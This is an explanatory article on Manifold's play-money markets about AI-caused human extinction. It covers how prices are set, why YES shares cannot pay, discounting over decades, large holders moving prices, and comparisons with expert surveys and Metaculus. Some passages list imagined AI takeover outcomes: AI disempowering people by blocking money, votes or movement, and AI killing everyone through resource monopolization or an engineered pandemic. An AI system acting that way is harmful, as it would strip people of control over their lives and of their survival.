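# Manifold's AI extinction markets and the problem of markets that cannot pay out

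## What the markets ask and how Manifold sets a price

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a claim serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Any user can write a question. Users have asked who will win the basketball championship and whether two companies will merge, and many have asked whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. People trade on these extinction markets even though nobody will be around to collect if the answer is yes. In June 2026, a busy one, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", stood at 14%.

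### Mana, shares and prices

The play money goes by the name of mana, written Ṁ. A new user gets Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more, but Manifold does not convert mana back into cash. In the company's own account, traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression. (On selected questions Manifold has also offered a sweepstakes version, in a second currency that winners could withdraw. Every question has a mana market either way.)

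Traders bet by buying shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.14, Manifold displays 14%. A NO share then costs Ṁ0.86, because the two shares together always pay Ṁ1.

The argument for reading the price as a probability is that traders who disagree with it have a reason to trade, and their trades move it toward their own estimates. If the price is 50% and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, each YES share costs Ṁ0.50 but is worth Ṁ0.60 to that trader on average. The trader therefore expects to profit by buying YES, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is lower than the price buy NO and push it down. The price settles roughly where neither group expects to profit from more trades. This assumes that winners can enjoy their winnings, which is true for NO in an extinction market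 but not for YES.

Traders don't have to hold their shares until the market resolves. A trader who buys YES at 10% can sell at 15% and keep the difference, whatever the outcome.

### How a trade moves the price

Manifold first matches a trader's order with any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated probability. It sends the rest to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so traders never have to wait for someone to take the other side.

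The program holds a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares. The rule for binary questions, which Manifold publishes in its reference for programmers, is that every trade must keep this quantity fixed:

*y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) = *k*

The constant *p* sets the opening price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, it equals the probability that the creator chose when setting up the question. The rule implies that the price of a small YES purchase is *pn* / (*pn* + (1−*p*)*y*), which equals *p* when the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares.

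For example, if *p* = 0.5 and the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the price is 50%. A trader then spends Ṁ10 on YES. The program turns the Ṁ10 into 10 YES and 10 NO shares, which it can do because a pair is always worth Ṁ1, as described in the code library *prediction_market*. The pool now holds 110 of each. To restore the fixed quantity, the program gives the trader about 19.1 YES shares and keeps 90.9. The trader has paid an average of about Ṁ0.52 per share, and the price has risen to about 55%.

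If the pool had been ten times larger, the same Ṁ10 would have moved the price only to 50.5%. How far one bet can move the displayed price therefore depends as much on the size of the pool as on anybody's opinion. The fee a creator pays to open a question funds the initial pool, and anyone can add to it.

The formula also keeps the price from ever reaching 0% or 100%, since that would mean emptying one side of the pool. Well before that point, the possible profit becomes too small to justify pushing the price further. In a pool that starts with 100 shares of each kind, a trader would have to spend about Ṁ895 on NO to bring the price down to 1%, and would make about Ṁ90 if NO won. Moving the price from 1% to 0.1% would take another Ṁ2,166, for at most Ṁ7 more profit. It is hard to see who would do that on a question that closes in 2100. A trader who thinks the chance of extinction is one in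 ten thousand has very little reason to push the price that low, so prices near 0% are a poor guide to how small a probability is.

### Who decides the answer

The person who creates a question normally resolves it by declaring the answer, which triggers payment. Creators may use their own judgment, and Manifold's moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. A creator can also resolve to a percentage, which splits the payout between the two sides. Trading stops at the closing date, though the creator can reopen the question and push the date back. Nobody gets paid until the creator resolves the question.

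A market can also resolve N/A, which cancels it and returns every trader's mana. Anyone who sold shares at a profit loses that profit, which can leave them with a negative balance. Only moderators and staff can now resolve a question N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to write questions that rely on that outcome.

These arrangements are routine for a question about a merger, but they are awkward for one about human extinction because each requires a living person to resolve the market.

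### The extinction questions

James Dillard created "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100". A June 2026 listing of his questions on Manifold shows it at 14%, with 814 traders and about Ṁ4.2 million traded. His next busiest question, on the 2026 NBA championship, had less than a twentieth of that volume. Prices for this horizon do not seem to have moved much. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an earlier survey of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, found questions about extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all priced at 12% or 13%. It is unclear whether "wipe out" would apply if a few hundred people survived in a bunker, and by default Dillard decides.

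Another Manifold user, Martin Randall, has a version with an earlier date, 2030, which the LessWrong survey had at 5%. A question by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI-caused extinction is highly likely, stood at 13% on the same date. Unlike Randall's, Yudkowsky's question resolves N/A before the period it covers is over. Nick Allen has posted questions for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, but few people have traded on them.

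The user jack widened the question to extinction from any cause before 2030 and wrote the most careful rule of these markets. The market resolves NO "if at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030". The definition of a human comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting. It covers biological creatures descended through live births from people of about the year 2000, or able to have viable offspring with them. It excludes AI systems and "ems", which are minds copied into computers. The surviving human can be anywhere in the observable universe.

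The rule does not specify when the question resolves YES. When Randall complained that this was misleading, jack replied that YES was certainly the intent if no humans were left, but that he could not promise anyone would be able to carry it out. He noted an exception in which everybody had uploaded their minds into computers. No biological humans would remain, so the question would resolve YES, and the uploaded holders of YES shares could collect if Manifold was still running. This payout relies on a definition of extinction that most people would not have in mind when they read the title.

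Some users create markets about the details of an AI extinction rather than its likelihood. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists several that he created. The most active is "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", where the leading answer when he wrote was a gradual monopolization of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Another is about who would have built the AI. He also lists other users' questions, including Jonathan Ray's "If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?", a joke that fairly summarizes the problem.

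Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* closes in 2100 and has surprisingly detailed rules. If another AI built the fatal system, the organization behind the last human-designed system in the chain is responsible. If people used the AI as a tool, its developer is still responsible unless the AI's part was trivial. If several systems were necessary, all their makers are responsible. The rules don't specify who would apply them after an extinction, or what should happen to the market in 2100 if people are still alive.

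### Outcomes that leave someone to pay

Manifold users also trade on bad outcomes other than extinction, and these differ in how many people could collect their winnings.

The question closest to full extinction is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which concerns AI reducing the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had looked for the questions that AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk. This market could in principle pay out, since there may be survivors, but if the world starts with eight billion people, a trader's chance of being one of the last 5,000 is less than one in a million. A commenter on Manifold's question about AI killing a billion people makes a related point, that very few people expect the site to exist in such a world. A YES holder therefore has almost no better chance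 of collecting than in a market on full extinction.

Disempowerment is another matter. In the broad sense it means that people stay alive but AI systems take decisions out of their hands. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, from the same study, sets a much lower bar. Any one of five events would be enough for YES:

- AI systems block at least 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or block domestic holders from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
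- They keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy out of a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.
- They restrict internet access for more than 10% of a population for three months.
- They legally restrict where more than 5% of citizens can live or work, for a year.

One commenter objected that this is far from what most people would call disempowerment, which sounds more like an AI taking over a national government. The objection is reasonable, since under the current rules an overly strict fraud filter at a few large banks might be enough. But the low bar also makes this an ordinary question, because practically everybody would survive to check the answer and spend the mana.

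The near-extinction question has a separate price for each of several preconditions, one of which is this kind of disempowerment. The price was 34% if disempowerment happened before 2030 and 8% if it did not. The disempowerment question was also at 34%, so the three prices imply about a 17% chance of near-extinction this century (0.34 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.08). This is weak evidence, because two people had traded on the first question and five on the second.

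Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, created by the user tailcalled, includes both kinds of outcome in one market. It closes in 2150 and offers five futures borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. "AI-Dystopia", in which the technology does great harm but civilization recognizably continues, was at 9%. "Paperclipalypse", in which AI causes "our extinction or similar", was at 16%. The creator promises to try to resolve the market but calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. A commenter joked that in an AI dystopia the market would be forced to resolve to the happy future with benevolent AI gods. The joke has a point, since survivors can be paid only if whoever is in charge lets an honest resolution stand.

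Other creators make humanity's survival a condition of the question. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* explicitly resolves N/A if humanity is extinct. The creator also confirmed that a superintelligence that had killed many people would count as "benign" if the species survived, so the survivors would be paid at the favorable end of the scale. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* resolves according to a poll in 2100 on how high people in 2023 should have put the risk of extinction, or of a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Its definition of humanity includes non-biological successors that people chose to become, so it counts uploaded minds as alive, whereas jack's rule would count them as extinct. Randall asked what would happen if the creator was dead by 2100, a fair question about any market with such a distant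 date.

The prices below come from different moments, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Question | Date | Price | Traders | Could a winner collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity (Manifold, Dillard) | 2100 | 14% | 814 | NO only |
| Which AI future (Manifold, tailcalled) | 2150 | 16% extinction, 9% dystopia | 51 | Yes in a dystopia, no after extinction |
| Which organization(s) (Manifold, Kendiukhov) | 2100 | 55% Anthropic, 48% OpenAI | 9 | No |
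| Population below 5,000 (Manifold) | 2100 | 4% to 66%, by precondition | 2 | YES in theory |
| Administrative disempowerment (Manifold) | 2030 | 34% | 5 | Yes |
| Reason humanity is alive (Manifold) | 2035 | 33% "AI winter", the top answer | 28 | Yes; N/A if extinct |
| Experts' verdict on 2023 (Manifold) | 2100 | 38% | 17 | Yes |

Apart from Dillard's, these markets are tiny, although Tailcalled's later grew to 117 traders, according to a June 2026 listing from Manifold. In a market this small, a few traders can move the price a lot. An earlier Manifold snapshot of the question about organizations shows eight traders, Ṁ446 traded in total and OpenAI at 24%. After one more trader and another Ṁ50 of trading, a twentieth of what Manifold gives every new account, OpenAI was at 48%, and NVIDIA and Amazon had each dropped from 28% to 20%.

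## Why a YES share cannot pay and what that does to the price

Traders have a reason to move a price toward their own estimate only if they expect to be paid when they are right. In an extinction market, traders who buy YES and hold their shares to the end cannot expect to be paid.

### What Ṁ100 buys a pessimist

Take Dillard's market on 2100 at the 14% that Manifold showed in June 2026, and a trader who believes the chance is really 40%. If the pool is deep enough that one purchase barely moves the price, Ṁ100 buys about 714 YES shares. On paper these are worth 0.4 × 714, or Ṁ286, so the trader should expect to nearly triple the stake. The actual payoffs look different:

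| Use of Ṁ100 | Humanity survives to 2100 | AI wipes out humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Buy YES at Ṁ0.14 | Ṁ0 | Ṁ714, with nobody to collect it |
| Buy NO at Ṁ0.86 | Ṁ116 | Ṁ0 |
| Keep the mana | Ṁ100 | Ṁ100, with nobody to spend it |

Only the survival column matters to a trader who wants mana, and in that column NO beats the alternatives at any price below Ṁ1. The trader's 40% chance of extinction therefore doesn't affect the choice. NO is the better purchase even though its expected payout is only 0.6 × 116, or about Ṁ70, for Ṁ100 spent, because the trader loses the Ṁ100 only in a world where they are dead and couldn't use it.

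*Probability of AI-caused disaster* concludes that traders have an incentive to bet NO, because only NO can pay a profit. If everyone held their shares to the end and cared only about the payout, they would push the price toward zero whether they thought the risk was 1% or 90%.

### Sixteen percent in 73 years

The price is well above zero in large part because the market doesn't resolve until 2100. A NO share bought for Ṁ0.86 in late 2026 pays Ṁ1 in 2100, a gain of about 16% over 73 years, or roughly 0.2% a year. The trader can't use the mana in the meantime without selling the share. A near-certain share that costs Ṁ0.97 and pays out next month earns 3% in a month, a return that takes the extinction share about fifteen years. Traders who think 14% is far too high therefore have very little reason to correct it.

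People who bet real money usually want much more than 0.2% for waiting. On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, betting NO on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 paid 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated this cost of waiting across Polymarket. They treated a price as the probability of the event multiplied by a discount for the time until payment. To isolate the discount, they looked at contracts where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never sharply reversed. Since the outcome was close to certain, most of the gap between the price and a full dollar should be payment for waiting. The average return traders required was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly the researchers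 selected the highest-priced contracts. Leftover doubt about the outcomes probably makes these figures a little too high.

Even the lowest of these rates, 3.1% a year, has a large effect over 73 years. A trader who wants that return and is certain that humanity will survive would pay only about Ṁ0.11 for a NO share that pays in 2100. If YES stood at 89%, this trader would still have no reason to hold NO until then. The extrapolation is rough, since over 90% of the observations in Gebele and Matthes' calibration sample were within 180 days of settlement, and traders cannot invest mana in bonds. But the gap between 0.2% and 3% is wide enough that the exact rate hardly matters.

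YES and NO buyers also tie up different amounts per share. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model by the economist Werner Antweiler in which this difference biases prices. When the price is near 20%, a two-cent error gives YES buyers a return of about 11% but NO buyers only 2.5%, because a NO share costs about four times as much. YES buyers are therefore more likely to beat what they could earn elsewhere, which pushes low prices up. High prices are pushed down for the same reason.

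In an extinction market nobody buys YES for the payout, but anyone who buys it for another reason can raise the price with much less mana than other traders need to bring it back down. Consider a Manifold pool with *p* = 0.5 that holds 2,479 YES and 403 NO shares, which puts the price at 14%. If one user spends Ṁ100 on YES, the price rises to 20%. Other traders then have to spend about Ṁ492 on NO to return it to 14%, and their combined profit in 2100 is the Ṁ100 that the first user spent.

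People disagree about how much distant dates distort prices in practice. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced when the outcome was far off, while prices close to expiry were reasonably accurate. It analyzed more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an earlier betting site. With over 100 days to go, the bias was between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20% and 80%.

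Maresca found a much smaller bias in simulated markets. Each had ten traders run by a language model, who received private evidence about an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Moving the resolution date from four days away to two years away added only about 0.7 points of bias, while an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted about 6. The share of traders' wealth in the market fell from 75% to 17%, but the traders who stayed kept the price roughly right. This is some reason to doubt the larger estimates, but a weaker one for extinction markets, where the wait is decades longer and the traders who stay have no payout to gain from correcting a price that is too low.

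The lock-up cost also shrinks as the deadline approaches. The LessWrong survey recorded a price of 5% for Randall's market on 2030. At that price, a NO share bought in late 2026 would earn about 1.7% a year, which is still poor but eight times the return on Dillard's market. Extinction prices should drift down as their dates get closer even if nobody changes their mind, so a falling price is weak evidence that traders have become more optimistic.

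### Why anyone buys YES

Slow returns on NO explain why nobody corrects a price of 14%, but somebody still has to buy YES for the price to reach that level. Some buyers may plan to resell at a higher price, for example after a month of alarming AI news.

*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (Neyman, 2025) describes a less obvious version of this trade. The Second Coming market resembles the extinction markets because, as a commenter pointed out, people would probably stop using money if Christ returned. YES still traded at around 3%. Neyman could easily explain why nobody bet the price down to 1%, since that would have meant locking up over $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. It was harder to explain why anyone bought YES.

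A friend who trades on Polymarket gave him the explanation he found most convincing, which is that YES buyers expect NO holders to run short of cash. Suppose one person buys YES for 3 cents and another buys NO for 97 cents. In November the NO holder sees a better bet on the New York mayoral election and is willing to sell for 95 cents to free up the money. That puts YES at 5 cents, so the first person can sell for a profit of 2 cents. Something similar happened in the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, Kamala Harris was at about 0.3% to win safe Republican states such as Kentucky. By election day the price was about 1.5% because NO holders wanted their cash for other bets, and anyone who had bought YES a week earlier could sell for five times what they paid.

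A well-known Manifold trader who knew the largest YES holders in the Second Coming market said this was part of their reasoning. The rest concerned the rewards Polymarket pays users who keep offers open. On Manifold, too, a NO holder who sells to free up mana raises the displayed chance of extinction, even though nobody has become more worried.

Resale alone probably can't hold up the price, though. Each buyer needs a later buyer, and whoever holds the shares at the end gets nothing. If every trader reasoned this way, nobody would want to be the last buyer, so nobody would want to be the one before that, and so on back to the present, and the price would collapse today. Some people must be buying YES for other reasons, or selling NO because they need the mana.

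Sometimes people buy YES to win a side bet. In February 2026 Polymarket ran a second market on whether the YES price in its market on Christ returning before 2027 would be above 5 cents at a set time. People then began buying YES in the original market, apparently to win the side bet. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* credits this explanation to the lawyer Ted Frank. The price rose from about 2.5 cents to a peak of 4.7, according to the news site InGame, so the side bet failed.

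A more likely reason to trade in extinction markets is to state a belief. A comment on Kendiukhov's list of markets calls them "mana-weighted polls", since traders cannot benefit from a YES resolution. In the comments on *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement and CAIS*, a post about a market on an open letter, a reader objected that prices cannot reflect probabilities if buying YES makes no money whether or not extinction happens. Manifold conceded in reply that extinction markets are less reliable than others, but argued that with play money the wish to find the truth can outweigh the wish to profit. It added that such a market would never work with real money.

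That defense is plausible, because mana has few uses and traders lose little by giving some up to make a point. But the price then depends on who enjoys making the point and how much mana they have, and traders get no reward for good estimates.

Finally, some YES outcomes might leave someone to pay, as in jack's example of people who have uploaded their minds. This could justify a price above zero. But to justify 14%, traders who care only about the payout would have to think that an extinction in which they could still use their winnings was about one-sixth as likely as survival (0.14 / 0.86). Few people who worry about AI wiping out humanity have that sort of extinction in mind.

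### The break-even price

The same reasoning gives a formula for any market that extinction could interrupt. Let E be the event that the market asks about, and X the event that humanity goes extinct before the market resolves. A trader who ignores worlds in which nobody can use the mana will break even on YES at a price of

P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X))

where P(X|E) is the chance of extinction if E happens. The top of the fraction is the chance that E happens and people are around to collect. The bottom is the chance that people are around at all. By Bayes' theorem the whole expression equals P(E | no extinction), the probability of E given that humanity survives.

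For example, a share might pay Ṁ1 if a die shows 4, 5 or 6, so its chance of winning is one half. A roll of 1, which stands in for extinction, cancels the bet and returns the stake. Three of the other five rolls win, so the share is worth Ṁ0.60. The formula also gives 0.5 × (1 − 0) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.60. If all traders worked this out, the market would display 60% for an event with a 50% chance.

If E is extinction itself, P(X|E) is 1, so the break-even price of a YES share is zero, however likely extinction is. For a NO share, E is survival and the break-even price is Ṁ1. Neither price includes a discount for waiting.

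Extinction can be treated as a refund, even though the dead do not get their stakes back, because mana left in an account would be just as worthless as mana lost on a bet. This reasoning is less convincing for dollars, which the trader could have spent and enjoyed before the end. In the die example, a trader who would otherwise have enjoyed the stake whatever the roll should pay at most 50 cents for YES and 33 cents for NO, so neither is worth buying at a market price between 50% and 67%. Borrowing the stake restores the original result, provided the lender charges little interest and is repaid only after the market resolves.

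### Why other markets shift too

The formula also applies to questions about other topics. If an event makes extinction less likely, YES is worth more than the event's probability, because the event is more likely in worlds where winners can collect. For example, if the risk of extinction is 10% overall but 5% given the event, YES is worth 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, times the event's probability. If that probability is 67%, YES should trade at about 71%. YES should trade below the event's probability if the event makes extinction more likely.

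A YES share is worthless to a trader who dies, even if other people survive. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a plague that kills half of all people, and a trader has an average chance of surviving it. That trader should pay only about Ṁ0.01 for YES. For nuclear war, the right price might even depend on where the trader lives, since someone in Australia may be more likely to survive to spend the winnings than someone in Washington.

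A similar argument applies to interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect humanity to go extinct next year have no reason to save today. Widespread belief in extinction should therefore push interest rates up, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings.

For most real-money markets the shift is probably too small to trade on. Many of the longest-dated questions on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi close within about a year, and few people think the risk of extinction in one year is very high. For example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of advanced chips and so delay AI. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 15% chance of human-level AI this year and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone, for a total risk of 3%. If an invasion cut the chance of human-level AI to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.2%. A YES share on the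 invasion would then be worth 0.998 / 0.97 times its probability, or about 9.3 cents if the invasion has a 9% chance. Fees or a small change in opinion could easily outweigh the extra 0.3 cents.

The direction of the shift is often unclear. An AI safety law might pass because the government is careful, which suggests lower risk, or because something has frightened the legislators, which suggests higher risk. Timing also matters, because the formula only counts extinctions that happen before the market resolves. If the question is whether a president will press a button that launches every nuclear missile three weeks later, the winners have three weeks to collect, so traders have no reason to discount YES for the deaths that follow.

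The correction can be large over decades. A trader who puts the risk of extinction before 2100 at 40% divides by 0.6, so a YES share in an event that has a 30% chance and rules out extinction would be worth Ṁ0.50. But over that long, the cost of locking up mana would probably outweigh the correction.

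## What the prices show and how they are cited

Traders who care only about payouts would not keep the price of "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14%. The price could still be informative if it reflects what people on Manifold believe. Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, have argued about this since at least 2023.

### A poll in which mana buys votes

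*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that the prices aren't very informative and "trade more like opinion polls" because of the missing payout and the long wait. The commenter who called the markets on Kendiukhov's list mana-weighted polls was less dismissive, and thought a poll might be what he wanted. It could be interesting in its own right, as long as readers read it as a poll.

As a poll, though, the market would weight people unequally. A pollster counts each person once, but a Manifold user with Ṁ100,000 to spare can move the price more than many newcomers combined. People who think the price is about right have no reason to trade, so it barely reflects their views. The two sides also pay different amounts to move the price. In the example pool from the previous section, it took Ṁ492 of NO to undo Ṁ100 of YES, which favors people who want to raise the alarm over people who think the alarm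 is silly.

Prices in small markets are also very unstable. When "Which AI future will we get?" had 51 traders, "Paperclipalypse", the outcome that includes extinction, was at 16%. It was at 9% after four more traders and another Ṁ351 of trading, and at 30% when the market had 69 traders.

| Outcome | 51 traders, Ṁ3,275 traded | 55 traders, Ṁ3,626 traded | 69 traders, Ṁ5,804 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
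| AI-Fizzle | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16% | 9% | 30% |

News about AI may explain some of the change in prices. But it took just Ṁ351, about a third of what Manifold gives each new account, to nearly halve the extinction price and push the price of the outcome in which AI has little impact close to zero. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that a significant change in a forecast implies that something important has happened, but in a market this small it may only mean that a new trader has placed a bet.

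### The large holders

Dillard's market has 814 traders, so a newcomer can't move it much, but a rich user might. In 2024 a critic on the EA Forum, who had used Manifold daily for about 400 days, argued that a few very rich accounts had held some long-term markets, often on AI extinction, at the prices they wanted, even though this was practically guaranteed to lose them mana. The critic acknowledged that they might think this was the right thing to do because it drew attention to the risk. The critic later commented that some of these accounts had made most of their mana in markets where the only thing to predict was how other rich users would spend theirs.

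A Manifold employee replied, mostly about accuracy. The critic had compared Manifold's Brier score of 0.168 with Metaculus's 0.111. Brier scores measure the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The employee said the questions were too different to compare, because Manifold's 130,000 markets include many personal ones, and that Manifold had recently cut bonuses and stopped accounts from going into debt. He did not respond to the point about extinction markets, beyond a general remark that traders can profit by correcting any bias they see. They can't do that when the price of extinction is too low. Another frequent user, who defended Manifold at greater length, conceded that the incentives fail for extinction on any platform "because you'd be dead".

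The Brier scores are of little use for judging the extinction markets. They measure accuracy only on questions that have resolved, and since nobody would be left to score a YES, every scored extinction question will have resolved NO.

Some evidence suggests that large holders influenced the price. In mid-2023 the market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 25%. Manifold told a skeptical reader that its main concern about the price was how many YES shares a user called Catnee held. It added that the price was fairly stable, with buying on both sides and no huge limit orders holding it in place. Catnee was also the biggest winner in "Whales vs Minnows", one of the spending contests that the critic had in mind. The user who defended Manifold said that by mid-2024 Catnee had lost all of those winnings on bad predictions.

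*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a blog post from September 2024, mentions a Manifold market from about a year earlier that gave an even higher chance, 30%, of AI wiping out humanity by 2030. The writer is an economic adviser and developer at PlayMoney, a competing play-money site, so had a reason to pick an embarrassing example. But Manifold's own 25% from a few months before makes the number believable.

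By early 2025 the price of Randall's 2030 market, presumably the same one, was 5%. The approaching deadline explains only a little of that fall. A 25% risk in mid-2023, spread evenly over the years to 2030, would still have been about 20% in early 2025. It is also hard to believe that AI became several times less alarming over those months. Manifold stopped lending mana to traders in 2024, and at least one big YES buyer had lost heavily. The most likely explanation is that the traders who had been holding the price up ran out of mana or stopped trying, though only the trading history could show whether that is right.

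### Does the price match what experts say?

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* relies on a Manifold price more heavily than anything else written about these markets. The post starts from 13% and describes the Manifold market, along with expert surveys, as the expert consensus that anyone with a higher estimate must argue against. It then counts the arguments for doom as one bit of evidence and arrives at 30%. The correct figure is 23%, because one bit of evidence doubles the odds from 13:87 to 26:87. The 30% seems to come from reading the doubled odds, about 0.30 to 1, as a probability.

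The post doesn't mention the missing payout. A reader argued in the comments that a market that can only ever pay one side should be heavily skewed toward that side. The writer doubted that the skew was large, because Manifold uses play money, so most people probably answer in good faith, and because the result isn't noticeably different from expert surveys. The reader answered that this gives up everything that is supposed to make a market better than a survey, and that if the price is just a strangely weighted poll, one might as well use the survey. When the writer pointed out that Manifold, Metaculus and the surveys all came out at 5% to 10%, the reader replied that this only showed they were correlated.

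The reader has the better of this exchange. Good faith may well explain why the price isn't zero, but it doesn't make traders well informed. The agreement is also looser than the writer suggested, because estimates of this kind vary enormously:

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
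| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 21 people at an AI conference, 2025 | p(doom) | Median 10%, mean 18.7% |
| 59 people in a survey on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Dillard's market, June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity by 2100 | 14% |

The first two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) debated the risks with specialists. The 2023 figures come from a comment on Manifold about a large survey of AI researchers. The conference figures come from a user who polled people at ICLR, a machine learning conference, to resolve a Manifold question.

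Almost any price between 0.4% and 34% would have matched someone's estimate, so a match with one survey is weak evidence that a market works. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. The public's median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% down to 1 in 15 million, depending partly on whether researchers asked for percentages or odds.

The 2030 prices are harder to reconcile with expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century. A catastrophe presumably requires less harm than extinction, yet Randall's market priced extinction before 2030 at 5%, even after a large fall.

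### Forecasts that cost nothing

Metaculus forecasters stake nothing and earn points for accuracy. The EA Forum critic saw this as an advantage for extinction questions. On Manifold, even a trader with perfect foresight has to tie up mana to warn people.

Forecasts on Metaculus are much lower. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, written by the user jzima (2017), covers extinction from any cause and stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. lbiii (2024) asked about near-extinction from AI alone in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and 76 forecasters put it at 2%. Manifold's version of that question, from the same research project, has a price for each precondition, and the prices for disempowerment imply about 17%. That figure comes from trades by at most seven people, so the 2% deserves far more weight.

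Free forecasts don't entirely solve the problem of the missing payout. Normally, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but enters 1% expects to lose points, because the penalty is severe if the event happens. After an extinction, nobody would be alive to care about the penalty, so a commenter on the extinction question proposed, half joking, that everyone enter the lowest number allowed.

Others replied that this argument makes little sense for 2100. One of them estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given forecaster will still be alive and a 15% chance that the forecaster will still care about the points. The product is about 1 in 10,000, so even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. The same user thought the argument might partly apply to questions with closer dates, which is a reason to be more careful with Metaculus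 forecasts for 2030 than for 2100.

In another thread, about whether prediction markets can be trusted, a commenter claimed that Metaculus avoids the problem because forecasting there is free. Someone objected that forecasters might still want to be able to say that "Metaculus thinks X", and that a distant resolution date leaves little reward for being right. A third person replied that, from what they had observed, bad incentives seemed to cause trouble mainly on questions with fewer than ten forecasters, and that people nearly always enter what they believe when the score is a century away. If that is right, a forecast from 1,800 people should not be distorted in this way.

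A bigger reason for caution is that Metaculus displays the median forecast, while a market price behaves more like a mean, since a few people with strong views can move it a long way. In 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks.) Most of the 70 thought extinction very unlikely, but a minority thought it likely enough to pull the mean up to roughly Manifold's price. Some of the gap between 1% on Metaculus and 14% on Manifold may therefore come from comparing a median with something closer to a mean. An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' main extinction question also shows a range, from 0.1% to 8%, and 14% is outside it.

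### Prices that cannot all be right

The Manifold user jack noticed that his market on extinction from any cause before 2030 stood below one of Randall's on extinction by AI. If the dates match, one of the prices must be wrong, because extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI. The dates appear to match, since jack's market depends on whether anyone is alive on January 1, 2030, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* lists Randall's as a question about the years before 2030. The link that jack posted breaks off before the year, so he could have meant another market, but he treated the gap as a real error. He blamed the conjunction fallacy (the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one) and the incentives, which he thought turn from a strength into a weakness on questions about extinction.

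The missing payout explains why the error could last. If the any-cause market is at 10% and the AI market is at 14%, a trader can buy YES in the first for Ṁ0.10 and NO in the second for Ṁ0.86. At least one of these shares must pay Ṁ1, so the trader is apparently guaranteed a profit of Ṁ0.04. With ordinary questions, traders would keep doing this until the gap closed. Here the YES share only pays after an extinction, so a trader who wants to spend the winnings does better to skip it and make Ṁ0.14 on the NO share alone. Nobody then has a reason to push the any-cause price up, and traders who push the AI price down have to wait until 2030 for their payout.

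Randall's market is at 5%, while Yudkowsky's question with the same date is at 13%. These prices don't strictly contradict each other, because Yudkowsky's question resolves N/A before the answer is known. The LessWrong survey offers two explanations for the gap. Traders in Randall's market have more reason to buy NO, and people who agree with Yudkowsky are more likely to find his question. It adds that these people may also know more about AI risk, so the higher price isn't necessarily less accurate.

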